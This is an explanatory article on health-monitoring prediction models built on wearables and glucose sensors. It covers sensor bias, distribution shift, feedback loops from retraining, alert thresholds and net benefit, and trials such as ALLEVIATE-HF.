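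The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. In the Fitbit study, the standard deviation of the error during hard cycling was 26.5 for people with dark skin, larger than the average error, so a few very bad readings must have produced most of that average. Mulholland and colleagues removed extreme errors before comparing averages. Both studies are small, and the light-skinned group in the Fitbit study was all women, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Kostrna and colleagues also found larger relative errors in people with the darkest skin in their sample, but that group had only four people.

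Gaps in a watch's data could affect a warning system more than the watch's average error. Heart-failure patients often stop using their devices when they get worse, so a model may learn to treat missing data as a danger sign. If the watch also loses the signal more often on dark skin, the model will give patients with dark skin too many alerts, or too few if the software discards days with too many gaps.

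Movement disturbs the signal in everyone. *Optimization and pre-use suitability selection for wrist photoplethysmography-based heart rate monitoring* reports Fitbit heart rate errors of 3.8% for walking, 8.5% for running and 13.4% for rowing. Wearing the device three finger-widths above the wrist instead of one reduced the error by 11.4 percentage points. Sleep is the best time to measure. In *Assessment of Physiological Signals from Photoplethysmography Sensors Compared to an Electrocardiogram Sensor*, 25 healthy volunteers wore sensors for ten days, and the heart rate error during sleep was below 1 beat per minute.

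Heart disease makes sensor readings less accurate. *Analysis of a Medically Certified, Wrist-Worn Sensor* reports poor accuracy during moderate activity in patients with heart failure or narrowed heart arteries. In persistent atrial fibrillation, where some beats produce only a weak pulse, six older wearables had an average error of 7 beats per minute at rest and 28 at peak exercise, according to *Wearable Devices for Exercise Prescription and Physical Activity Monitoring*. In *Monitoring of ventricular rate in atrial fibrillation patients through an app*, 61% of an optical pulse app's readings were off by more than 20 beats per minute when the true rate was above 110. A model that uses a fast heart rate as a warning sign would therefore get its least accurate data from patients with fast heart rates.

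### Who wears the watch

The volunteers in the three skin-tone studies were 23 to 26 years old on average, several decades younger than most people with heart failure. People who buy smartwatches also tend to be younger and better off than heart-failure patients. The Toronto team handed out watches, but a product that relies on people's own watches reaches only those who have one.

Income matters because it is strongly linked to the base rate. Liley and colleagues found that 20-year-olds in the most deprived tenth of Scottish areas had about the same rate of emergency admission as 70-year-olds in the least deprived three-tenths. A model trained on watch owners from wealthy areas could therefore understate the risk in poorer areas, even if it used age as an input.

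### New drugs

Beta-blockers, a standard treatment for heart failure, slow the heart. Suppose a patient's resting heart rate averages 74 with a standard deviation of 2, and a new beta-blocker lowers it to 66. A month later she retains fluid and her heart rate rises by 5, to 71. Compared with her old baseline, z = (71 − 74) / 2 = −1.5, and she seems to be doing better than usual. Compared with a baseline measured after the drug took effect, z = (71 − 66) / 2 = 2.5, which could trigger an alert. Stopping the drug raises her heart rate above this new baseline and causes a false alarm.

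Wearables can detect drug effects. *Wearable devices and cardiovascular health* (Hughes, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 53 people with atrial fibrillation and heart failure wore Fitbits. The devices showed that beta-blockers and digoxin, another drug that slows the heart, had similar effects on heart rate. But the accuracy studies provide little evidence about patients taking such drugs, because Hung and colleagues excluded people on beta-blockers and Mulholland and colleagues excluded anyone taking a drug that alters heart rate.

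SGLT2 inhibitors make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, along with some water. They lower glucose and weight and reduce heart-failure admissions, so a model trained before they came into use will overstate risk for patients taking them. They can also change activity data. In a trial of 476 people with heart failure that Hughes and colleagues review, daily steps tracked the change in quality of life after treatment with the SGLT2 inhibitor canagliflozin.

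In people with diabetes, SGLT2 inhibitors can occasionally cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, while glucose is close to normal. A near-normal reading is therefore less reassuring in someone taking these drugs, which is an example of concept shift.

GLP-1 drugs reduce appetite, and people taking them lose weight for months. If a patient loses half a kilogram of fat in a week but retains half a kilogram of fluid, their weight doesn't change, and an alert based on weight gain won't sound. These drugs also slow stomach emptying, which delays the rise in glucose after a meal. A forecast based on a peak 40 to 60 minutes after eating will be too high at first and may be too low later.

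### The FreeStyle Libre 3 correction

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could show falsely low readings. The company traced the fault to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors in the United States came from that line, and Abbott estimated that about half had already been used or had expired. It had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, including 57 in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States.

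The US FDA's notice, *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, gives a later count of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. The agency put the recall in its most serious class on 4 February. The reports associate these harms with the fault but don't establish that the sensor caused each injury or death.

Suppose a sensor reads 30% too low. The wearer's glucose is 115 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, so in half an hour it will be 85, which is safe. The sensor shows about 80, falling by 0.7 a minute, so a straight-line forecast gives 59. A low-glucose alert sounds, and the wearer drinks juice she doesn't need. Later her glucose reaches 250, but the sensor shows 175, which is within the usual target range. No high alert sounds, and she may skip insulin she needs. In type 1 diabetes, going without enough insulin for hours can lead to ketoacidosis.

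The usual test of a forecast would not reveal the problem, because it compares the forecast with later readings from the same sensor. In this example the measured error would even be 30% smaller, because the sensor understates every rise and fall by 30%. Detecting the fault requires a measurement from another source, such as a finger-prick. Abbott wrote in its customer notice, *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*, that it learned of the problem when users reported incorrect low readings.

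### When acting on predictions changes the data

Acting on a model's predictions changes the data later used to evaluate and update it, even if patients, devices and drugs stay the same. Suppose a heart-failure model flags 100 patients who share a certain pattern of readings, and 40 of them would be admitted without extra treatment. Nurses treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the admissions. Ten patients are admitted, so only 10% of the alerts appear correct instead of 40%. A model retrained or recalibrated on these records would put the risk for this pattern at 10%, which is too low for patients who don't get the extra treatment.

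If the clinic acts only on predicted risks above 15%, nobody with this pattern gets extra treatment once the new model is in use, and admissions return to 40 in 100. The next retraining raises the predicted risk back to 40%, and the cycle repeats.

A more gradual response gives a different result. Suppose nurses do less for patients with lower scores, so that the share of admissions they prevent is proportional to the score and reaches 75% at a score of 40%. Each new version then learns

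new risk = 0.40 − 0.75 × old risk

| Version | Risk it gives the pattern | Admissions per 100 such patients while it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10 |
| 2 | 10% | 33 |
| 3 | 33% | 16 |
| 4 | 16% | 28 |
| After many versions | 23% | 23 |

The score ends up accurately predicting that 23% of these patients will be admitted, but the clinic has 13 more admissions per 100 patients than with the first version.

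Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove the general result that repeated retraining either settles where the predicted risk matches the risk observed after staff act on the prediction, or ends up swinging between two values. It swings when staff respond so strongly that a one-point rise in the score lowers the observed risk by a point or more. They also show that a better training method can give worse performance in practice. Their proof assumes that each round has new patients and that staff always respond to the score in the same way, so real clinics will not follow the pattern exactly.

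Scotland's health service has used a score for the risk of emergency admission since 2006. The third version, introduced in 2012/13, covers almost the whole population, and general practitioners can see their patients' scores. Liley and colleagues trained a fourth version on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already act on the third version's scores. If extra care had protected patients with some risk factor, the new version would treat that factor as harmless. They suggested showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which avoids underestimating risk but slightly worsens AUROC and calibration.

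Another remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients whose care the model doesn't guide. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs current data on such patients. The drawback is that, in the example, every 100 flagged patients in the hold-out set would have 30 admissions that the alerts could have prevented. Recording what staff did after each alert also helps, and doesn't require withholding alerts from anyone. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, point out that if staff follow the alerts closely and the model seems to get worse, the alerts may be working.

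### Self-fulfilling predictions

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model used to decide who gets ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, but the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients die without the machine, and after the hospital retrains the model on their outcomes, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for similar patients.

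van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that such a model can harm patients and still have a good AUROC. In their example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest, which means those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the people it helps most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUROC stays good or rises.

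The same can happen with heart failure. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients whose risk of admission is 40% without extra nursing and 10% with it, and another 100 whose risk is 5% with or without it. The model separates the two groups but can't rank patients within them.

| Who gets extra nursing | Admissions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 0.75 |
| The high-risk group | 15 | 0.59 |
| Everybody | 15 | 0.59 |
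| Only the low-risk group | 45 | 0.75 |

To interpret a change in a model's AUROC, we need to know whom the clinic treated before and after. If a clinic starts by treating nobody and then uses the model to treat the high-risk group, it prevents 30 admissions, but the AUROC falls. The AUROC rises when a clinic that treated everybody runs short of nurses and keeps them for the patients most likely to do well, which causes 30 admissions. Good calibration can also mislead. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment is useless for making decisions, because it has changed nothing. They prove this for a simple case with two groups of patients, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

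### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Some protection is possible at the moment of prediction. The software can check whether the inputs resemble the training data and give no prediction if they don't, which researchers call abstention. One common check is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of readings lies from the training average and takes into account which readings normally rise and fall together. For two inputs with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and a correlation of r,

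d² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose heart rate and breathing rate have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. If a patient's heart rate and breathing rate are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average, d², is 2.5, which is ordinary. If the patient's breathing is equally fast but heart rate is 1.5 standard deviations below average, d² is 22.5. If the readings follow a bell-shaped distribution, only 1% of the training data would exceed 9.2, so the software rejects the second pair of readings even though neither is unusual by itself.

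A model may reject input from a patient on a beta-blocker with fluid in the lungs, whom the clinic needs to hear about. A rejected input should therefore lead to a phone call or a finger-prick test. If the patient has an event while the model is making no prediction, a fair evaluation counts it as a miss unless someone followed up the rejected input. If extreme readings are more common on dark skin, patients with dark skin will also get no prediction more often.

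A clinic can also check whether the watch is accurate enough on each patient before relying on it. In *Optimization and pre-use suitability selection for wrist photoplethysmography-based heart rate monitoring*, the Fitbit was accurate enough for two-thirds of 30 cardiac rehabilitation patients. Cleaning the sensor, shaving the forearm or moving the device improved the readings for half of the others.

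Abstention, where the model declines to make a prediction, works best against covariate shift, a change in the inputs. It can't detect concept shift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, if the inputs look normal. For example, a falsely low glucose reading of 75 mg/dL looks the same as a true one.

### Conformal prediction intervals

Instead of a single forecast, a model can give a range wide enough to reflect its past errors. Conformal prediction does this for any model, in four steps:

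1. Set aside n past forecasts that played no part in training.
2. Calculate how far each one missed, ignoring the direction, and sort the misses from smallest to largest.
3. For 90% coverage, take the miss at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. Report each new forecast as a range from q below it to q above it.

With 19 past forecasts, q is the 18th smallest absolute error. If q is 28 mg/dL, a forecast of 95 becomes a range of 67 to 123, and the user can see that low glucose is possible.

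The prediction range will contain the true value at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is and whatever shape its errors take, provided the new case and the past ones are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to have come in any order. Readings taken minutes apart from the same person don't meet this condition. It is safer to hold out whole patients and use one randomly chosen forecast from each.

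Distribution shift also breaks the condition. In the trials described earlier, 30-minute forecasts had an error of about 16 mg/dL in adults and teenagers and about 28 mg/dL in children under six. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range set using the adults and teenagers extends about 27 mg/dL either side of the forecast, and would contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time in the young children.

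The guarantee also holds only on average across all forecasts. If 1% of moments come just before a low, the ranges could miss every one of those, contain the true value at 91% of the other moments, and still reach 90% overall. If the past errors were measured against the sensor's own readings, the guarantee applies to what the sensor will show, so it doesn't protect against a faulty sensor.

If only P(x) has changed, giving more weight to past errors from inputs that are more common in the new group can approximately restore coverage. For other shifts, the software can adjust the range as results come in. For a 10% miss rate, it starts with a target of 10%, lowers the target by 0.9 percentage points after each miss, which widens the next range, and raises it by 0.1 points after each success. Over time, about one range in ten will miss, even if conditions keep changing.

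Software that corrects itself from observed results suits glucose forecasting, where the outcome arrives half an hour later and the software gets hundreds of results a day. It suits heart failure much less, because the example clinic has only about two decompensations a week among its 100 patients. The software would need months to correct itself, and by then patients may have new drugs or new watches.

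## Setting the alert threshold

A model that works on new patients still needs a threshold, the value at which a phone buzzes or a nurse gets a message. Before anyone wears a sensor, we can use simple arithmetic to predict how many true and false alerts a threshold will produce.

### From sensitivity and specificity to PPV

Suppose a model watches N patient-weeks, and a share π of them (the base rate) end in an event. With sensitivity Se, the model gives Se × π × N true alerts. It also gives a false alert in a share 1 − Sp of the event-free weeks, where Sp is the specificity, which makes (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) × N false alerts. PPV is the true alerts divided by all alerts, so N cancels:

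PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

Here are two possible thresholds for 1,000 heart-failure patients with a 1% risk of decompensation each week:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 85% | 98% |
| True alerts per week | 8 | 5 |
| Missed events per week | 2 | 5 |
| False alerts per week | about 149 | about 20 |
| PPV | 5% | 20% |

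Writing the formula with odds shows why the false alerts dominate:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [π / (1 − π)] × [Se / (1 − Sp)]

Before any alert, the odds of decompensation are 1 to 99. An alert multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 80/15, or about 5, at the lower threshold and 50/2, or 25, at the higher one. Increasing sensitivity to 100% at the lower threshold, with the same false positive rate, would raise the share of alerts that are correct to only 6%. For half the alerts to be correct at a sensitivity of 80%, specificity would have to reach 99.2%.

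Night-time lows are much more common. *Prediction of nocturnal hypoglycemia* used records from 463 people with type 1 diabetes, who had lows on 429 of 4,721 nights (9%). If lows occurred on 10% of nights, a bedtime warning with 75% sensitivity and 70% specificity would give 7.5 true warnings and 27 false ones per 100 nights, a PPV of about 22%. That is slightly higher than the PPV of the better of the two heart-failure thresholds, even though the specificity is far lower than for either.

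The base rate can also differ between datasets in a single project. For the bedtime model by Mosquera-Lopez and Jacobs, *Machine Learning Models for Blood Glucose Level Prediction* lists 17 lows in 117 nights in one dataset and 258 lows in 2,706 nights in another. With the model's published sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 72%, the PPV would be 36% in the first dataset and 26% in the second.

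The formula can also be used to check published figures. *Development and validation of an AI-driven blood glucose prediction system for pilots* reports a sensitivity of 92.5%, a specificity of 89.7% and a PPV of 78.4%, with lows at 4.2% of the test time points. At that base rate, the PPV should be about 28%. A PPV of 78% would need a base rate near 29%, so the team probably calculated its figures on different sets of time points.

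### The same alerts with a different outcome

PPV also depends on what counts as a correct alert. In the MultiSENSE study, which tested HeartLogic while doctors couldn't see the alerts, the PPV was 11.3%. That figure counted only hospital admissions for worsening heart failure, according to *Prospective evaluation of the multisensor HeartLogic algorithm for heart failure monitoring*.

The later study followed 104 Italian patients for a median of 13 months, with the threshold at its standard value of 16. Clinicians saw the alerts and acted on them. They judged 60 of the 100 alerts clinically meaningful. They hadn't known about the problem in 48 of those 60, and 43 of the 48 led to action, most often a higher diuretic dose or another change of drugs. Of the other 40 alerts, 8 came with treatment changes unrelated to heart failure, 3 with lung problems, and 29 had no explanation.

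Most of the gap between 11% and 60% comes from different definitions of a correct alert. The Italian patients had 16 heart-failure admissions, and alerts preceded 11 of them. If only admissions counted, at most 11 of the 100 alerts would be correct, almost exactly the MultiSENSE figure.

The 60% is generous because an alert counted as meaningful if it led to treatment, even when a clinician raised a diuretic dose just in case. The 11% is harsh because an alert counted as false if it led to treatment that prevented an admission. The clinic examinations are a partial check. Doctors found a physical sign of heart failure, such as swollen legs or crackling lungs, at 34% of visits during an alert and 18% of visits outside one, but they knew about the alerts when they examined the patients.

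The gap is even larger for an older alert. In the first phase of SENSE-HF, which tested chest impedance alone, the PPV for an admission within 30 days was 4.7% (McBeath, Angermann and Cowie, 2022, *Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care*). In a later phase, clinicians examined patients after 210 alerts and found worsening heart failure in 80 cases (38%).

The definition also affects false-alert rates. Boston Scientific's *HeartLogic Performance in Clinical Practice* lists unexplained alerts per patient-year in five studies, falling from 1.47 in MultiSENSE to 0.41, 0.37, 0.25 and 0.13 in the others. Clinicians who phone a patient on the day of an alert will find explanations, such as a skipped tablet, that a blinded study doesn't look for, so the falling rates don't show that the algorithm kept improving.

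### What a wrong alert costs

Suppose acting before a real event does an amount of good B, and acting when no event is coming does an amount of harm H. If the risk is p, acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p* = H / (H + B)

The threshold therefore depends on the response, even when the model and the patient stay the same. The ratios in this table are invented to show the pattern:

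| Response to the alert | B ÷ H | Act when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| A phone call from a nurse | 50 | 2% |
| A bedtime snack | 9 | 10% |
| Extra diuretic without an examination | 3 | 25% |

A missed night-time low can be very dangerous. Almost half of all severe lows happen at night, according to *Machine Learning Models for Nocturnal Hypoglycemia Prediction in Hospitalized Patients*. Doctors have linked night-time lows to dead-in-bed syndrome, in which a person with diabetes who seemed well dies during the night.

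An unneeded snack does little harm by comparison, but it does some. *Bedtime snacking and glycemic deterioration in young children with type 1 diabetes* (2025) describes a randomised trial that gave children aged five to eight 10 grams of carbohydrate after dinner on three nights. The trial measured their glucose for six hours and compared it with a night without the snack. A child who didn't need the snack may spend part of the night with high glucose, and this could happen often if the warning is wrong most nights.

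Extra diuretic is riskier, because in a patient without excess fluid it can lower blood pressure and reduce blood flow to the kidneys. Over a third of the patients in the Italian HeartLogic study already had chronic kidney disease. People's reactions to an alert can also cause harm. McBeath and colleagues describe the DOT-HF trial, in which an implant sounded an alarm and heart-failure admissions rose by 79%. Many of these admissions were short and probably unnecessary.

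A clinic can partly solve this problem by responding in two steps. For example, a nurse could first phone each patient flagged by the 157 weekly alerts at the lower heart-failure threshold. If the calls reveal a worrying symptom or a change in habits in 75% of the real cases and 10% of the false ones, 21 patients remain, of whom 6 are about to decompensate. Those 21 patients have a 29% risk, up from 5% before the call, which could justify a diuretic that the alert alone would not.

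The first call after an alert doesn't always find the cause. The HeartLogic study describes a 67-year-old man who reported no worsening symptoms after an alert on 8 January. A week later the alert was still on, and when the nurse phoned again, he mentioned that he had stopped his diuretic at the end of December. He restarted it, and the index was back below 6 by 29 January.

### Net benefit

Net benefit turns this trade-off into a single number for a whole group:

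net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × [p* / (1 − p*)]

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false ones and N the number of periods. The last factor equals H ÷ B, which puts false alerts in the same units as true ones. The alternatives to using the alerts are never acting, which has a net benefit of zero, and always acting.

Apply it to 1,000 nights of the bedtime warning above, with 75 true warnings and 270 false ones. Someone who eats a snack every night would have 100 useful snacks and 900 unneeded ones. This table multiplies the net benefit by 1,000:

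| One useful snack is worth | p* | Follow the warning | Snack every night | Never snack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 unneeded snacks | 3% | 66 | 70 | 0 |
| 9 unneeded snacks | 10% | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.3 unneeded snacks | 30% | −41 | −286 | 0 |

In the middle row, following the warning is as good as catching 45 lows with no unneeded snacks. In the top row, the person fears lows so much that eating a snack every night is better than following the warning. In the bottom row, the person is better off ignoring the warning.

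Following the warning is better than never snacking if p* is below the warning's PPV of 22%, and better than snacking every night if p* is above 3.8%, the risk of a low on nights without a warning (25 lows in 655 nights). So although the model's PPV looks mediocre, the model is useful to anyone whose limit is between about 4 and 25 unneeded snacks for each useful one.

The net benefit calculation gives every true alert the same value. If a snack prevents only half of the lows it is meant to prevent, B is half as large and p* has to rise. Measuring that fraction requires a study of what happens after the alerts.

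A comparison of two thresholds should use the number of extra false alerts for each extra event caught, not each threshold's average. In the heart-failure table, the lower threshold has about 19 false alerts for each true one. But moving down from the higher threshold catches 3 more events and adds about 129 false alerts, or 43 for each extra event. That could be acceptable if the response is a phone call, but far too many if it is a diuretic.

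Many studies choose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The study of pilots marks this point on its chart. The index has no explicit weights for missed lows and false alerts, but choosing a threshold by it implies a trade-off between them. When lows make up 4.2% of time points, there are about 23 safe time points for each low, so the index picks the best threshold only if catching one low is worth 23 false alerts. At a base rate of 1%, catching one low would have to be worth 99 false alerts, and few teams would defend either number.

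### Two bedtime rules

Accu-Chek's current manual for Roche's Night Low Predict divides the risk of low glucose into normal (under 30%), high (30% to 60%) and very high (above 60%). Users can get a notification when the risk is high or very high. Suggested responses are to keep carbohydrate by the bed, consider less long-acting insulin, and eat something rich in protein or fat.

A threshold of 30% implies, by the formula for p*, that the benefit of a useful response is only 2.3 times the harm of an unneeded one. That ratio seems low for a snack and more reasonable for a cut in insulin. The manual describes high risk as significantly above the user's normal risk, so the company may have chosen 30% to make the warning stand out from an ordinary night. Keeping a snack within reach takes almost no effort and would make sense at a much lower risk. The app suggests the same actions at the yellow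 and red levels, so the 60% boundary only adds urgency.

The definition of a low also varies. Accu-Chek's *What should I do if I get a Night Low Forecast*, a help page for African users, gives the same 30% rule but defines a low as below 3.3 mmol/L (60 mg/dL) instead of 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL). A 30% chance of falling below 60 mg/dL is more dangerous than a 30% chance of falling below 70.

The app can still improve on the older rule of eating carbohydrate when bedtime glucose is under 120 mg/dL. In a made-up example from Roche Diabetes Care's *How to use the Night Low Predict Feature*, a man called Paul has a reading of 134 at bedtime and a high risk of a low before 1:30 a.m. Under the older rule, he would have gone to bed without a snack.

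In *Predicting and Preventing Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes*, Mosquera-Lopez and Jacobs set the warning level for their bedtime model at the predicted overnight minimum glucose, in mg/dL, that gave the highest expected net benefit. In outline, this means trying a range of warning levels on past nights, counting the true and false warnings at each, and keeping the level with the highest net benefit.

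The best alert threshold may not be 70 mg/dL. Suppose the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 mg/dL. A forecast minimum of 83 means a 30% chance of a low, and a forecast minimum of 102 means a 10% chance. Someone who would eat a snack at a 10% risk should be warned at any forecast below 102, even though 102 is well inside the safe range.

The two systems make different trade-offs. Applying their published accuracy to 1,000 nights with 140 lows gives:

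| | Roche's app | Bedtime model |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 77 | 132 |
| Missed lows | 63 | 8 |
| False warnings | 72 | 241 |
| PPV | 52% | 35% |

The bedtime model catches about 54 more lows but gives 169 more false warnings, or roughly 3 for each extra low. It is the better choice for anyone who would accept more than three unneeded snacks to catch one more low, which probably includes most people who live alone or don't feel their lows. The comparison is rough, because the two teams tested on different people and the bedtime model's sensitivity was estimated from 17 lows. If its sensitivity were 71%, the bottom of the confidence interval, it would give between 7 and 8 more false warnings for each extra low.

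The response can vary with the predicted risk instead of being triggered at a fixed threshold. Mosquera-Lopez, Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues (2024), in *Combining uncertainty-aware predictive modeling and a bedtime Smart Snack intervention*, match the size of the snack to the predicted lowest glucose, so a mildly risky night calls for a small snack. The response can also be automatic. *Type 1 Diabetes Hypoglycemia Prediction Algorithms* describes an early system that paused an insulin pump when enough of its five algorithms predicted a low. It prevented 60% of night-time lows when three algorithms had to agree and 84% when two did. Pausing the pump doesn't wake anyone, which is a reason to require only two, although pausing too often lets glucose rise.

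*Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* recommends setting alert thresholds for each person and changing them for exercise, illness or the time of day, partly so that people don't start ignoring their alarms.

### Why the threshold needs calibrated risks

The formula for p* gives a threshold on the true risk, so it only works if the model's predicted risks are accurate. If a model doubles every risk, a 30% threshold triggers warnings at a true risk of 15%. Training with lows weighted 99 to 1 causes a much larger error. A predicted risk of 30% then corresponds to a true risk of about 0.4%, and the app would warn its user almost every night.

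Roche's levels could have the same problem. Herrero and colleagues report the night model's accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, none of which measures whether a low follows on 30% of the nights rated at 30%. A PPV of about 52% is compatible with a 30% threshold, because the warnings would include nights with risks from 30% upwards, but it is also compatible with other thresholds. Only a calibration test on past nights could show whether the predicted risks match how often lows occur.

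A team doesn't need calibrated risks if it chooses the threshold from counts in past data, as the bedtime model does. The HeartLogic threshold of 16 isn't a probability either, so a clinic can judge it only by what followed past alerts. Such a threshold depends on the base rate and the error size in the old data. If a new drug halves the number of decompensations, an alert at 16 will be about half as likely to be real.

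### Alerts per patient and per clinic

Specificity doesn't tell a clinic how much work to expect, because the answer depends on how often the model makes a decision. If it makes n separate decisions a year for each patient,

alerts per patient-year = n × [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

At 85% specificity, a model that classifies each patient once a week gives about 8 false alerts per patient-year, and one that does so every day gives about 55. LINK-HF's specificity of about 85% was a daily figure.

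Rules for grouping alerts matter just as much. Patients in the Italian HeartLogic study spent 15% of their time above the alert level, so the device's specificity, counted by day, was also around 85%. Yet clinics received only 0.93 alerts per patient-year, because HeartLogic stays in one alert until the index has clearly recovered, and an average alert lasted about two months. Treating each day above the level as a new alert would have produced about 55 alerts per patient-year from the same readings.

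For a clinic with 500 patients, these rates become a weekly workload:

| Rule | Alerts per week |
|---|---|
| Weekly model, sensitivity 80%, specificity 85% | 78 |
| Weekly model, sensitivity 50%, specificity 98% | 12 |
| HeartLogic at 0.93 per patient-year | 9 |

If each alert takes twenty minutes to check, the first rule needs 26 hours of nursing a week and the second needs 4. A clinic with one part-time nurse can't run the first rule, whatever its calculated net benefit. The nurse would phone some of the patients and leave the rest, which would in effect raise the threshold without anyone deciding to.

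The Italian clinics also reviewed every patient's data once a month, which is work the alerts might replace. There were 1,113 of these reviews and 100 alerts. The reviews led to action on 11 heart-failure problems, or 1% of reviews, while 43% of the alerts led to action on a problem the clinicians hadn't known about. This comparison somewhat overstates the alerts' advantage, because an alert came on average 14 days before the next scheduled review, and the clinic had often dealt with the problem by then. Even so, a hundred reviews for each useful finding is a poor use of a nurse's time, and a clinic could calculate the same ratio for any alert it is considering.

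## Trials of acting on the alerts

An alert prevents an event only if it comes early enough, someone acts on it in time and the action works. Suppose a heart-failure model warns of 70% of events, staff act in time on half of those warnings, and treatment prevents half of the events it reaches. The share of events prevented is

0.70 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.175

or about one in six. A better model that warns of 90% of events would raise this to 22.5%. Persuading staff to act on 90% of the original model's warnings would raise it to 31.5%.

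A one-in-six reduction in events is also hard to detect. A trial with two equal groups needs about 850 events to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. At the event rate in the MultiSENSE test group, that would take about 5,400 patient-years of follow-up. Most trials in this field are much smaller, so a neutral result often can't rule out a modest benefit.

### Why the comparison group needs hidden alerts

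The easiest study to run compares the same patients before and after a clinic switches the alerts on. *Impact of Multisensor CIED-based Heart Failure Monitoring on Mortality, Heart Failure Hospitalizations*, a systematic review, describes one in which 68 patients had 27 admissions for decompensation before the clinic activated HeartLogic and 7 afterwards. But admissions might have fallen without the alerts. Clinics tend to pay attention to patients who have just had a bad year, and a bad year is often followed by a better one even without any change in care. New drugs can also reduce admissions over the same period.

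Only seven of the 30 studies in the review examined whether monitoring reduces heart-failure admissions. Two of the seven were randomised trials, and neither showed a significant reduction. The studies that compared patients with historical controls did show one.

A stronger design gives every patient the sensor, calculates alerts for all of them, and hides the alerts in one of two randomly assigned groups. Any difference in outcomes beyond chance then comes from what people did with the alerts.

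### ALLEVIATE-HF

In the ALLEVIATE-HF trial, investigators at 52 US sites implanted a Medtronic loop recorder under the skin of 711 patients with heart failure, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary (*ALLEVIATE-HF*). The patients were 71 years old on average, and 68% had hearts that emptied normally. All had recently been hospitalized for heart failure, received intravenous treatment for it, or had a blood test showing strain on the heart.

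Software used the recorder's data to identify periods of high risk. For the 357 patients in the intervention group, alerts went to a central team of nurses, who checked for reasons not to treat. If they found none, the patient took a higher dose of diuretic for four days, following a plan drawn up in advance. The other 354 patients received standard care. Medtronic funded the trial (HealthDay, *Device-Driven Nurse-Led Intervention Safe but Neutral for Heart Failure Outcomes*, 2026).

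The main result was a win ratio, which is based on pairing every patient in one group with every patient in the other, making 126,378 pairs in this trial. Statisticians compared each pair first on cardiovascular death, the most serious outcome, then on heart-failure admissions, outpatient heart-failure events, a symptom questionnaire and the distance walked in six minutes, stopping when one patient had done better. The events had to fall within 60 days of the start of a high-risk period. The ratio is the intervention group's wins divided by its losses, so a value above 1 means the intervention group did better.

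Butler, Kahwash and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Based Nurse-Managed Personalized Heart Failure Interventions*, report a win ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.01, P = 0.06), or 79 wins for every 100 losses. The result goes against the intervention and is close to statistical significance.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Patients with at least one high-risk alert | 58% in the intervention group, 62% in the observation group |
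| Serious adverse events linked to the extra diuretic | 3 in 931 treatments (0.32%; the safety limit was 5%) |
| Win ratio | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.01) |
| Win ratio after adjusting for starting symptom scores | 1.02 (0.80 to 1.31) |
| Hazard ratio for cardiovascular death and heart-failure events | 1.43 (0.95 to 2.15) |

The intervention group began the trial with slightly better symptom scores (66.2 against 63.1 out of 100). Adjusting for this difference raised the win ratio to 1.02, probably because patients who start with better scores have less room to improve. This analysis was exploratory, and even the adjusted result shows no benefit.

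### Were too few patients treated?

Butler and colleagues suggest that their approach was too conservative. Only 31% of first alerts led to treatment within 14 days, and only 64% of patients who had an alert received the treatment within six months. In the intervention group, 80 deaths or heart-failure events followed a high-risk alert, and in 83% of these the patient had not been treated within 14 days. The most common reasons for not treating were a recent change in heart-failure drugs and another medical condition that could complicate the assessment.

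The arithmetic from the start of this section partly supports them. Sensible Medicine's *Good Ideas Need to Pass Muster in the RCT*, a critical commentary, gives 133 events in the intervention group and 93 in the observation group. If the 80 events are among the 133, alerts came before about 60% of events. If the extra diuretic prevents half of the events it reaches, treating 31% of alerts would prevent about 9% of events (0.60 × 0.31 × 0.50). With 226 events, the trial could reliably detect only a reduction of about 31% or more, so it had little chance of showing a benefit even if the drug worked well.

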